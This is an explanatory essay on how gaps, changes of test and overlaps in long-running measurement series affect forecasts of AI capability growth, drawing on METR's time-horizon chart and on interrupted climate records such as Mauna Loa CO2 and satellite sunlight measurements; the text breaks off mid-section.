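# Why unbroken long-running measurement series matter for forecasting AI capability trends

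## What a measurement series is and how forecasters of AI use one

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models to learn what the models can do and what harm they might cause. Some of their work produces a measurement series, which is a set of repeated measurements of the same quantity by a method kept comparable over time, like pencil marks on a door frame that record a child's height each birthday. Evaluators also run one-off evaluations, which they design for one model, risk or decision and make no commitment to repeat. Both kinds of work draw on the same staff and money, so an evaluator that loses part of its budget may have to choose between continuing its existing series and keeping the freedom to run one-off evaluations.

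Many forecasts of AI progress extend a line through past measurements. The best-known line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which charts the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart closely for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that verdict and disputes it. Many expectations about AI therefore depend on an organisation that has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by private philanthropy.

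### Ways in which a series goes wrong

The door frame also serves to illustrate the other terms that come up whenever people argue about damaged records.

| Term | Meaning | On the door frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A period with no readings, with the same method and scale before and after | The family forgets the seventh birthday |
| Break in scale | A change of instrument, task set or method, after which earlier and later readings do not compare directly | The family moves house, starts a new door frame and now measures the child in shoes |
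| Overlap | A period, or a set of models, that both the old and the new method cover | On one birthday the parents measure the child barefoot and in shoes |
| Splice | The joining of two series into one by estimating the offset between them | The shoes add 3 cm, so the parents subtract 3 cm from every later mark |
| Saturation | The state of a test so nearly solved that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones | A paper height chart ends at 150 cm, and two tall cousins both reach the top |
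| Revision | A recalculation of past readings after someone corrects an error or improves the method | The parents discover that the tape had stretched and redo the old figures |
| Backfilling | Measuring an earlier period afterwards | A dated photograph beside the door lets the parents work out the missing height at seven |

A gap in a series leaves the remaining readings comparable, but a break in scale can make readings on either side of it hard to compare even when none are missing. People tend to call both interruptions. After the forgotten birthday, the marks for six and eight are still on the same wood, and anyone can work out how much the child grew between them. After the move and the shoes, the family may have a mark for every year and still not know how much the child grew in the year of the move.

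A measurement series is unusually easy to backfill in AI because an evaluator can run an old model on a new test, as long as someone still has a working copy.

### Level, rate and change of rate

A forecaster takes from a series the current level, the rate of change, and some evidence on whether that rate has itself changed. If a quantity grows exponentially from a current level of H₀, and its rate of growth is given by a doubling time of D months, then after t months it stands at H₀ × 2^(t/D). The formula holds only if D stays constant, so the forecaster also has to check whether D has changed.

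Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, followed these steps to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra could not tell whether the recent doublings had come faster than the long-run trend, and so raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, because METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks were close to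 saturation.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than Cotra's modest adjustment might suggest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) got doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 from the same series. Over two years, a doubling time of 210 days multiplies the time horizon by about 11, and one of 135 days multiplies it by about 42, so two forecasters who agree on today's level can make two-year forecasts that differ by nearly a factor of four. Greenblatt also used the series to rule out very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant horizons of eight hours by that August. The measured horizons were well short of that.

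A single evaluation, however good, supports only the first step of such a forecast. Suppose Evaluator A saves up for one excellent test in Year 4, while Evaluator B runs a cheaper test every year. The invented figures below show the longest task, in minutes of expert time, that each year's best model can complete.

| | Evaluator A, accurate to 2% | Evaluator B, accurate to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | no reading | 10 |
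| Year 2 | no reading | 20 |
| Year 3 | no reading | 40 |
| Year 4 | 150 | 160 |

Evaluator A knows the Year 4 level better than Evaluator B does. But a reading of 150 minutes is consistent with models having managed either 140 minutes or 15 the year before, so A cannot use it to forecast Year 5. Evaluator B can see that the figure doubled each year and then quadrupled in the last. B forecasts 320 minutes for Year 5 if the old pace returns and 640 if the new one holds. Even if the 10% errors all fall in the least helpful direction, the figure grew more than threefold in the last year and less than two and a half fold in each earlier year. With errors of 25%, the possible ranges for old and new growth would overlap, and B could no longer be sure that the rate had changed, though the general upward trend would still be clear. Detecting a change in the growth rate takes more accurate readings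 than detecting the trend itself.

Evaluator A could still get the rate by running the models from Years 1 to 3 on the new test, but doing so would mean backfilling a series.

The rate can be right even when the level is wrong, as long as the error stays proportionally constant. If every reading is too high by the same factor, the factor cancels when a forecaster divides one reading by another, so the doubling time is unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026) found something close to this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's chart that carried uncertainty about how long people take on each task through to the final estimates. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,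 and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis did not test for the possibility that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could alter the doubling time because the error would then grow along the scale.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection to talk of rates in *General capability*, arguing that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra warmth, and that AI capability has no such scale. Fithian (2026) gives an example in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier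 than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models that improved at a steady pace would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and the chart would show a speedup there. Forecasters can still predict the reading itself, such as the time horizon in December 2027, but a speedup in the readings is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up, and taking readings more often would not fix this problem.

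### The main AI series and who keeps them

Forecasts of AI rely mostly on three kinds of series. One is METR's time horizons, which METR gets by comparing models' success on software tasks with the time the same tasks take human experts. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest instalment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

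Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Records of it measure an input to AI rather than an ability. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an early count at OpenAI in 2018, and the research organisation Epoch AI now keeps the main public database. It also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that it estimates jointly from 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI).

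Benchmarks are joined because individual ones saturate, typically within one to three years according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The forum essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of the models of 2035, because nobody has yet built a benchmark hard enough to test them. A forecast that far ahead needs a scale that remains usable after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (at its medium setting). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values fixed as Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

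Epoch AI also runs tests that are closer to one-offs, which provide information that an index cannot. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A manager deciding what work to give an AI would learn more from this result than from any number of ECI scores, but a forecaster would want to know how close the models of a year earlier had come to that standard.

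### An early case for continuous measurement

The argument for ongoing measurement is older than METR's chart or the ECI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to build a permanent capacity to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes over time. They take economic statistics as their model. Governments use figures such as inflation to manage the economy, but for AI they convened experts when a question came up, a process Whittlestone and Clark judged "too ad-hoc and slow".

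Whittlestone and Clark discuss Gender Shades, a 2018 project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type. Although this one-off audit led IBM to update its system, Whittlestone and Clark still wanted such tests to run continuously, partly because companies keep changing their systems after an audit. They also note that Gender Shades built on a dataset and a method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had developed earlier. This publicly funded groundwork allowed the audit to be quick and focused.

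Whittlestone and Clark doubt that private bodies can be relied on to keep measurement series going. Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick and stow items from 2015 to 2017, then retired it, as they understood it, because progress had disappointed the company. They concede that ad hoc gatherings of experts can be the best source of information where very little is known or where changes come in quick succession, and the second condition describes AI in 2026 fairly well. But they reply that without continuous monitoring nobody would know when to call the experts in. Using a series to decide when to commission a one-off study is sensible for a government that can pay for both. Whittlestone and Clark do not say which to drop if it cannot, and they do not estimate how much worse a forecast becomes when a series loses a reading.

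### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The claim that unbroken series matter for forecasting can mean two things. In the strong version, an evaluator must take every reading, because each missed one harms forecasts in a way that later work cannot repair. In the weak version, the evaluator may skip readings as long as each new one can be compared with the old ones, either because the method is the same or because the old and new methods overlap enough to link their results reliably.

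An evaluator who accepts the strong form budgets for every scheduled reading first and spends what is left on one-off evaluations. An evaluator who accepts only the weak form can take fewer scheduled readings in a bad year and spend the savings on one-off evaluations, but has to set money aside for an overlap whenever the task set changes.

METR's series already falls short of the strong form. On its page for the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases entirely. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a reading. Some forecasters have written the weak form into their rules. Under the rules of *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, METR may replace its tasks if the new set is a clear successor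 with comparable difficulty at the same horizon length.

The best support for the strong form is the speed of the field. If time horizons double every three to four months, as The Star reported in April 2026, they grow roughly three- to fourfold during a six-month gap, and a change of pace could begin and end within it. Past records can show whether this has ever happened. Supporting the strong form would require cases in which a missed reading, with the scale unchanged, spoiled a forecast or hid an important change. For the weak form, the evidence would be cases in which people recovered from gaps but not from a change of method made without overlap between the old and new methods. If gaps and such changes of method have generally done little harm, the evaluator with the shrinking budget should spend it on one-off evaluations.

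## What gaps and changes of scale do to a trend estimate

Calculation can settle part of the dispute between the strong and the weak form. If we know the dates of the readings and the size of their random errors, we can use textbook statistics to work out how uncertain the fitted trend is and how much that uncertainty grows when readings go missing or the scale changes.

Whether time horizons are doubling every seven months or every four changes a two-year forecast by a factor of nearly six. Seven months is the long-run figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which left open whether growth had sped up since 2024. Four months is close to the pace that journalists reported in early 2026.

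On a logarithmic scale with base 2, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings a year. A doubling time of seven months gives a slope of 12/7, or about 1.7, and a doubling time of four months gives a slope of 3. Suppose the evaluator takes twelve readings, one every two months, and each has a random error with a standard deviation (its typical size) of half a doubling. METR's readings are about that noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes confidence intervals that often reach a factor of 2 in both directions, which is one doubling, or about two standard deviations, each way.

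### How precisely twelve readings fix a growth rate

The usual method, least squares, draws the line that makes the squared vertical distances between the line and the readings as small as possible in total. Its slope is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the date of reading i, t̄ is the average date, yᵢ is the reading itself in doublings, and Σ means a sum over all the readings. Each reading counts in proportion to its distance in time from the average date, so the earliest and latest have the most influence. If the errors are independent of each other and all have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), then

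variance of the slope = σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

For n readings spaced one unit of time apart, the sum in the denominator is n(n² − 1)/12. The variance is therefore 12σ²/(n(n² − 1)), or about 12σ²/n³ unless n is very small. So running a series for twice as long cuts the variance to about an eighth. Having twice as many readings halves it, and spreading them over twice the time divides it by another four.

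In the example, the sum is 143. The standard error of the slope, the square root of its variance, is 0.5/√143 = 0.042 doublings per two months, or 0.25 a year. The two candidate rates differ by 1.3 doublings a year, about five standard errors, so the forecaster is very unlikely to confuse them.

### A gap in the middle

Suppose the evaluator runs short of money, skips the middle four readings and then resumes with the same test. The skipped readings are closest to the average date, so they had the least influence on the slope. The precision of the slope depends on the sum of the readings' squared distances from the average date, which is about n³/12 for n evenly spaced readings. The middle third contributes only about (n/3)³/12, or one part in 27, so losing it raises the standard error by a factor of about √(27/26), or 2%. ICES's *Power calculations*, a guide from the International Council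 for the Exploration of the Sea to detecting trends in its monitoring data, uses the same kind of regression and does not require consecutive years.

Losing the last four readings instead of the middle four would raise the standard error by 85%. An ongoing gap is always at the end of the series, so a forecaster working during the gap has a much less precise trend estimate than one looking back on it two years later.

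Resuming the readings doesn't reveal what happened during the gap. In the example, the gap lasts ten months, from the fourth reading to the ninth. Suppose the horizon quadruples in that time. Steady growth with a five-month doubling time could produce this. A seven-month doubling time for a little under five months, followed by a four-month doubling time, could also produce it, as could nine months of no progress followed by a single model that quadrupled the record. All three histories fit the readings on either side of the gap, but they suggest different forecasts.

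The loss is large when the forecaster wants to know whether the pace has changed. Suppose the doubling time fell from seven months to four at the midpoint of the series, and the forecaster fits a line with a bend in it to estimate the difference between the two slopes. The standard error of that estimate is 1.0 doublings a year with all twelve readings and 1.9 without the middle four. It grows because the main evidence of a bend is how far the middle readings fall below a straight line between the ends, and the evaluator skipped those readings.

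The true difference is 1.3 doublings a year, but even with the unbroken series, the forecaster has only a 23% chance of finding a change larger than two standard errors. With the gap, the chance falls to 9%. If each reading were twice as accurate, the chances would rise to about 70% without the gap and 26% with it.

These figures support the strong form more than the 2% does, but only for questions about a change of pace and only if the loss is permanent. An evaluator who can still run the models released during the gap on the unchanged test can fill in the missing readings.

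### A change of test with no overlap

In another version of the example, the evaluator takes all twelve readings but replaces the test after the sixth. The new test's readings differ from the old one's by an unknown constant offset. The forecaster can still measure growth within each half, but comparisons between the halves no longer help estimate the slope, because any difference could come from the offset. Each half contributes (n/2)³/12, an eighth of the original total, so the two together retain a quarter of the information. The variance of the slope estimate quadruples and its standard error doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51 doublings a year.

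A change of scale does less harm when it falls nearer to either end of the series. If a fraction τ of the readings come before the change, the share of the information about the trend that remains is τ³ + (1 − τ)³, which simplifies to 1 − 3τ(1 − τ). With a change a quarter of the way through, 44% remains and the standard error rises by about half.

The candidate rates are now only 2.5 standard errors apart. If the true doubling time is four months, the chance that the estimate is more than two standard errors above the seven-month rate falls from over 99% to 70%.

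Changing tests at the midpoint does not make the estimate of a change of pace at that point less precise. Its standard error stays at 1.0 because the forecaster compares the slope on the old test with the slope on the new one, and neither slope depends on the offset between the tests. A gap has the opposite effect, leaving the estimate of the average rate almost unaffected but nearly doubling the uncertainty about a change of pace.

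The result holds only if the offset is constant. If the new test also stretches the scale, so that the same improvement in a model counts as more doublings, steady progress will look like an acceleration. AI tests may well differ in this way. METR's scale is uneven even within a single set of tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

### How many years it takes to detect a trend

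Environmental scientists have long had to plan around such problems, because instruments wear out and monitoring stations move. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, turned the variance of the slope into a rule for how long a station must run:

n* = [(3.3 σ_N / |ω₀|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- n* is the number of years of monthly readings that the station needs.
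- σ_N is the standard deviation of the noise, meaning the scatter of the monthly readings around the trend.
- ω₀ is the size of the trend per year, in the same units as σ_N.
- φ is the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's.

The 3.3 reflects how sure the scientists want to be. They count a trend as real if the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero, and they want a 90% chance of that happening when the trend exists. An estimate has a 90% chance of being no more than 1.3 standard errors below the true value, so the true trend must be 2 plus 1.3, or 3.3, standard errors above zero. The power of 2/3 comes from solving for the length of the series, because the standard error is inversely proportional to that length raised to the power of 3/2.

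There are 12n monthly readings in n years, so the 12 in the earlier variance formula cancels and the variance of the yearly slope is σ²/n³. With only m readings a year, the required time is longer by a factor of (12/m)^(1/3). For the AI example, with six readings a year, no autocorrelation and a difference of 1.3 doublings a year to detect, the formula gives about 18 months.

Autocorrelation lengthens the time needed to detect a trend because it produces runs of high or low readings that resemble trends. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of a 5% per decade trend in data with 10% noise. Detecting it takes 16.3 years if the noise is independent from month to month and 23.4 years if its autocorrelation, φ, is 0.5, so someone who ignored the autocorrelation would underestimate the time needed by about seven years.

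A sudden shift of unknown size multiplies the required years by 1/[1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3), where the bracketed term is the share of information that survives the shift, as derived above. The factor is largest when the shift comes halfway through the record, where it equals the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated this maximum exactly and got 1.55 to 1.59 for autocorrelations up to about 0.5, and slightly lower values beyond that. For a trend of 1% a year in ultraviolet radiation, with noise typical of American stations, a shift halfway through raises the wait from 11.9 years to 18.9. In the AI example, a change of test halfway through raises the wait from 18 months to about 28, even if no readings are missing.

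### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The errors so far have been random, but a test can also be wrong in the same direction every time. If the error is constant, it cancels out of the slope, because the weights (tᵢ − t̄) in the formula add up to zero. But if the error grows by d doublings a year, the slope is too high by exactly d. More readings do not correct this, because they all contain the same drift.

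METR's series had the second kind of error until March 2026. A mistake in its statistical model made the fitted success curves too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR recalculated the horizons and reported that the correction cut those of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If an error of that size had built up evenly over two years, a true doubling time of seven months would have looked like 6.4 months.

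Ignoring a change of scale can distort the slope much more. If a new test's results are δ doublings too high and the forecaster joins them to the old ones without correction, the slope is too high by 6τ(1 − τ)δ/n, where n is the length of the series in years. In the example, a new test that gave results twice as high as the old one's would turn a seven-month doubling time into one of 4.9 months. Weatherhead and colleagues found the same effect in ultraviolet readings from Albuquerque between 1978 and 1990. A single line fitted to the readings falls by 0.85% a year, four standard errors from zero. Once the fit allows for a drop in the level of the readings in September 1986, the trend becomes a rise of 0.1% a year with a standard error of 0.3%.

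Shifting the new readings until their average matches that of the old ones removes the offset, but it also removes real growth. Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues (2017) warn in *How long do satellites need to overlap?* that matching the three years before a break to the three years after it forces those six years to have almost no trend. In the AI example, matching the two halves this way would make a true doubling time of 4 months appear to be about 16 months.

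Unrecorded changes are even harder to correct for, because a jump in noisy data can look much like a steady drift. Weatherhead and colleagues describe a comparison of seven research groups that tried to find and correct jumps in temperature records from weather balloons. The groups disagreed about how many jumps there were, how big they were, and sometimes whether to correct upwards or downwards. Their corrections changed the trends by 35 to 80%. Keeping a dated note of every change to a test takes almost no effort and saves later forecasters from this guesswork.

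### What overlap buys

An evaluator can estimate the offset by running some models on both tests and averaging the differences. If every reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the difference between a model's two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 doublings. With m common models, the standard error of the average is 0.71/√m doublings, so halving it takes four times as many models. One standard error is a factor of about 1.6 with one common model and about 1.3 with three.

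The same square root applies when satellite operators decide how long to keep an old instrument running beside its replacement. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated in 2017 that two instruments measuring sunlight from orbit would need five months of overlap to determine the offset between them to within 1%, but two and a half years to identify a relative drift of 0.1% a year. In AI tests, a stretched scale corresponds to drift between instruments. Testing three common models of similar ability can reveal an offset but not a stretch, because a stretch shows only when the models are far apart in ability.

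Even a rough estimate of the offset makes the estimated slope more precise. Weatherhead and colleagues considered a ten-year series with an offset halfway through and an autocorrelation of 0.5. Not knowing the size of the offset multiplied the standard error of the slope by 1.8. With an outside estimate about as uncertain as the random part of a single month's reading, the factor fell to 1.6. With an estimate three times as precise, it fell to 1.2.

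If the evaluator in the AI example also runs the three latest models from the old test on the new one, the new test has nine readings over sixteen months instead of six over ten. The standard error of the growth rate then falls from 0.51 to 0.34.

| Design | Readings taken | Standard error of the growth rate (doublings a year) | Chance of telling a 4-month doubling time from a 7-month one | Standard error of a change of pace at the midpoint |
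|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken series | 12 | 0.25 | over 99% | 1.0 |
| Gap: middle four readings missing | 8 | 0.26 | over 99% | 1.9 |
| New test after six readings, no overlap | 12 | 0.51 | 70% | 1.0 |
| New test after six readings, three common models | 15 | 0.34 | 96% | 1.0 |

Eight readings on one unchanged test give a better estimate of the average growth rate than fifteen readings spread over two linked tests. To estimate that rate with limited resources, an evaluator should therefore skip readings rather than change the test. If the test saturates, however, the evaluator may have to change it.

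The standard error also depends on which models take both tests. If the evaluator reran the three oldest models instead of the three latest, it would fall to 0.25, as good as in the unbroken series. The new test would then cover the whole period except for a gap in the middle, which barely affects the standard error. In practice, very old models may fail almost every task on a harder test, and their scores would then provide little information. The figure of 0.34 may also be too high, because some of the scatter around a trend comes from particular models really being better or worse than the trend, and that part cancels when the same model takes both tests.

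### Where AI series depart from the textbook case

Companies release models at irregular intervals, but the general formula, with Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² in the denominator, works for any set of dates. METR plots each model at its release date, so measuring a model late does not affect the finished trend. However, gaps do little harm to the estimate only if the evaluator skips models for reasons unrelated to how well they would have performed. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and also tests some models out of curiosity, so the models it leaves out may differ from those it measures.

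The errors also differ in size. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models are usually the latest, so the noisiest readings are near the end of the series, where they affect the slope most. In the twelve-reading example, the first and last readings account for 42% of the sum that determines the slope's precision.

The errors are also not independent, because every model attempts the same set of roughly 230 tasks. Where METR lacks usable times from people, it relies on estimates of how long the task would take. METR reckons that about 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If several of the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, the horizons of all the strongest models will be too long. This error is nearly the same for models of similar strength but grows for stronger models,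 so it can act like a drift.

Fitting software tends to miss errors of this kind. Merchant, Woolliams and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Specifications for Climate Data Records*, generated 1,000 versions of an artificial 40-year record of sea temperature with a known trend. They added errors that persisted for about four years, a typical interval between major changes in the satellites. The fitted trends had a standard deviation of 0.011°C per decade around the true trend. The standard formulas gave uncertainties of only 0.003 to 0.005, and a method designed to allow for autocorrelation gave 0.007. When part of the error happens to rise steadily, it becomes part of the fitted trend and doesn't show up in the residuals. METR's confidence intervals and the standard errors in the table above could be too small for the same reason.

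Finally, growth may not be exponential. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not adopt a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. If growth is gradually speeding up, the average slope over two years understates the current pace, and the forecaster also needs to estimate the curvature. Skipping the middle four of the twelve readings raises the standard error of the curvature by more than 40%, compared with 2% for the slope.

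## Scientific records interrupted by budget cuts and lost instruments

The calculations so far treat a gap and a change of scale as separate events. In real records they often occur together, because the breakdown or budget cut that stops the readings can also permanently disable the instrument. Earth scientists have dealt with this since the 1950s, and a few of their records show how much damage an interruption did and how much of it could be repaired.

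### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide (CO2) at an observatory 3,400 metres up the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. The chart of the results became known as the Keeling curve. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that Roger Revelle, who was starting CO2 research at Scripps, wanted large surveys of the air and ocean about once a decade, while Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring continuously at Mauna Loa. Keeling took the job at Scripps but kept in touch with Wexler, and so got the continuous measurements. AI evaluators now have a disagreement much like Revelle and Wexler's.

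The monthly values in Keeling and Whorf's *Atmospheric CO2 concentrations (ppmv) derived from in situ air samples* (2001) allow a rough test of Revelle's plan. CO2 at Mauna Loa rises and falls by about 6 parts per million (ppm) each year as northern plants grow and decay, while in the 1960s the underlying level rose by less than 1 ppm a year. The annual average rose by 8.8 ppm between 1960 and 1970, but surveys in May 1960 and October 1970 would have shown a rise of 3.0 ppm, and surveys in October 1960 and May 1970 would have shown a rise of 14.2 ppm.

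Once frequent measurements had revealed the seasonal cycle, scientists could have allowed for it by always returning in the same month. Visits every tenth May from 1960 to 2000 would have found rises of 8.0, 13.4, 15.7 and 14.6 ppm, close to the rises in the annual averages. Those five readings, if made on one scale, would have shown both the rise and its acceleration. The Scripps CO2 Program argues that with so few points people would have asked whether the rise was a random fluctuation, or whether the later points were more reliable than the earlier ones, and it is probably right about how the public would have reacted.

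The readings stopped in early 1964. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025), federal cuts to the Weather Bureau, which ran the observatory, had threatened several projects there in 1963. Keeling saved the programme by appealing to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but not in time to prevent a shutdown. In a 1998 memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*, he concluded that such programmes "have no particular priority in the funding world". Keeling and Whorf's file has no values for February to April 1964 and no average for that year.

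The gap did not affect the main conclusion, that CO2 was rising, but it made Keeling's team more cautious about whether the rate of increase had changed. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) removed the seasonal cycle in three different ways, and all three showed growth slowing in the early 1960s and picking up after 1967. Because of the break in 1964, the team was "reluctant to rule out the possibility" that the slowdown was partly an instrumental artefact, and there was no second record from the northern hemisphere to settle the matter. The team's measurements at the South Pole showed similar changes, and the paper's abstract calls the changes "evidently a global phenomenon", a more confident claim than the text makes.

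The suspicion was reasonable, because in the 2001 version of the data the value for January 1965 is 0.13 ppm lower than for January 1964, and no other January between 1960 and 2000 is lower than the January before it. Comparing several months at once gives a less alarming picture. The figures below, calculated from Keeling and Whorf's values, cover June to December, the months with readings in every year.

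| Years compared | Rise in average June–December CO2 (ppm) |
|---|---|
| 1959 to 1960 | 0.82 |
| 1960 to 1961 | 0.81 |
| 1961 to 1962 | 0.73 |
| 1962 to 1963 | 0.42 |
| 1963 to 1964 (across the gap) | 0.63 |
| 1964 to 1965 | 0.62 |
| 1965 to 1966 | 1.25 |

The analyser restarting at a slightly wrong level cannot explain the whole slowdown, because that error would affect only the figure for 1963 to 1964. Growth had already slowed before the gap and was still slow a year after it. Gradual drift in the equipment could still have contributed.

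Drift was a bigger problem for the trend than the missing months of 1964. The analyser compared the air with reference gases stored in steel cylinders, which Scripps checked against others in a chain of comparisons going back to 1957. By 1974 the team had found two errors. The reference gases contained nitrogen where ordinary air also has oxygen and argon, which had lowered the readings by about 4 ppm. That is more than four years' growth, but the error was nearly constant, so it hardly affected the slope. The reference gases had also drifted by 0.06 ppm a year, which did affect it. Together, the corrections raised the measured increase between 1959 and 1971 from 9.7 to 10.7 ppm. The missing months made no difference to that figure. Keeling and colleagues could revise every reading back to the start because they had kept the records of the comparisons.

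### A second record, an eruption and the budgets of 2025 and 2026

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began its own measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974 and, according to its *Trends in CO2*, has run them in parallel with those of Scripps ever since. Keeling defended the duplication by arguing that NOAA's programme might one day have problems of its own. According to its data notes, reposted by DataHub, NOAA also uses the two records to measure error directly, basing the uncertainty of each annual average on how much the programmes' averages differ. This is a better guide than a formula that assumes independent errors, though it would miss a mistake that both programmes shared.

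In late November 2022 Mauna Loa erupted, and lava cut the observatory's power line and road. Within weeks, both programmes set up instruments on Maunakea, a neighbouring volcano about 34 km away. NOAA used readings from there to continue the Mauna Loa series until it resumed work at the observatory in July 2023. Because the method and the reference gases stayed the same, scientists had far less to correct for than they would after a change of instrument.

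Funding problems have threatened the Mauna Loa CO2 record more often than volcanic eruptions have. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at NSF and NOAA tried to move all CO2 monitoring to NOAA, but the Department of Energy kept the Scripps programme alive. At one stage, the programme had to produce two new discoveries a year from its data as a condition of funding, even though its value lies in repeating the same measurements every year. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reported that NSF later withdrew its support and the annual budget fell from about $700,000 to $350,000. Ralph Keeling, who runs the programme his father began, cut staff and kept the measurements going.

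Both programmes depend on NOAA, so having two protects the record less than if they were independent. NOAA runs the observatory, gives Scripps an annual grant and takes samples for it (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). In April 2025 the Trump administration was planning to cut $1.6 billion from NOAA and abolish its research branch, and SpaceDaily reported that the office that maintains the Mauna Loa measurements might also lose its lease. That August, Congress was leaving NOAA's budget largely intact. The administration's proposal for the 2027 fiscal year again included cuts to monitoring sites such as Mauna Loa, according to R&D World.

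Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) notes that the Senate's draft bill of November 2026 rejects the abolition of the research branch and keeps funding flat or slightly higher. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts NOAA's share at $6.2 billion. The bill is not yet law. Meanwhile, the readings continue, and they averaged 429.12 ppm in July 2026.

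### Two missing years of sunlight

One stubborn dispute over an interrupted record concerns total solar irradiance, the power of the sunlight reaching the top of the Earth's atmosphere. It is roughly 1,361 watts per square metre and varies by about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle. Climate scientists want to know whether it also has a long-term trend, since a brightening Sun would warm the Earth.

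NASA's first ACRIM (Active Cavity Radiometer Irradiance Monitor) measured sunlight from orbit from 1980 to 1989. NASA planned for its successor, ACRIM2, to overlap with it, but the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed many launches. ACRIM2 did not start work until autumn 1991, so the two instruments never measured the Sun at the same time. Readings from different radiometers of that era differed in absolute level by several watts per square metre, many times more than any plausible trend, so nobody could join the two records directly.

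Two weaker instruments had worked through the gap. One, on the Nimbus-7 satellite, measured the Sun often but had no good way to check its own sensitivity. The other, on the Earth Radiation Budget Satellite (ERBS), took readings only about once every two weeks. Either could serve as a bridge, B, between ACRIM1 and ACRIM2:

offset between the ACRIMs = (ACRIM1 − B) before the gap − (ACRIM2 − B) after it

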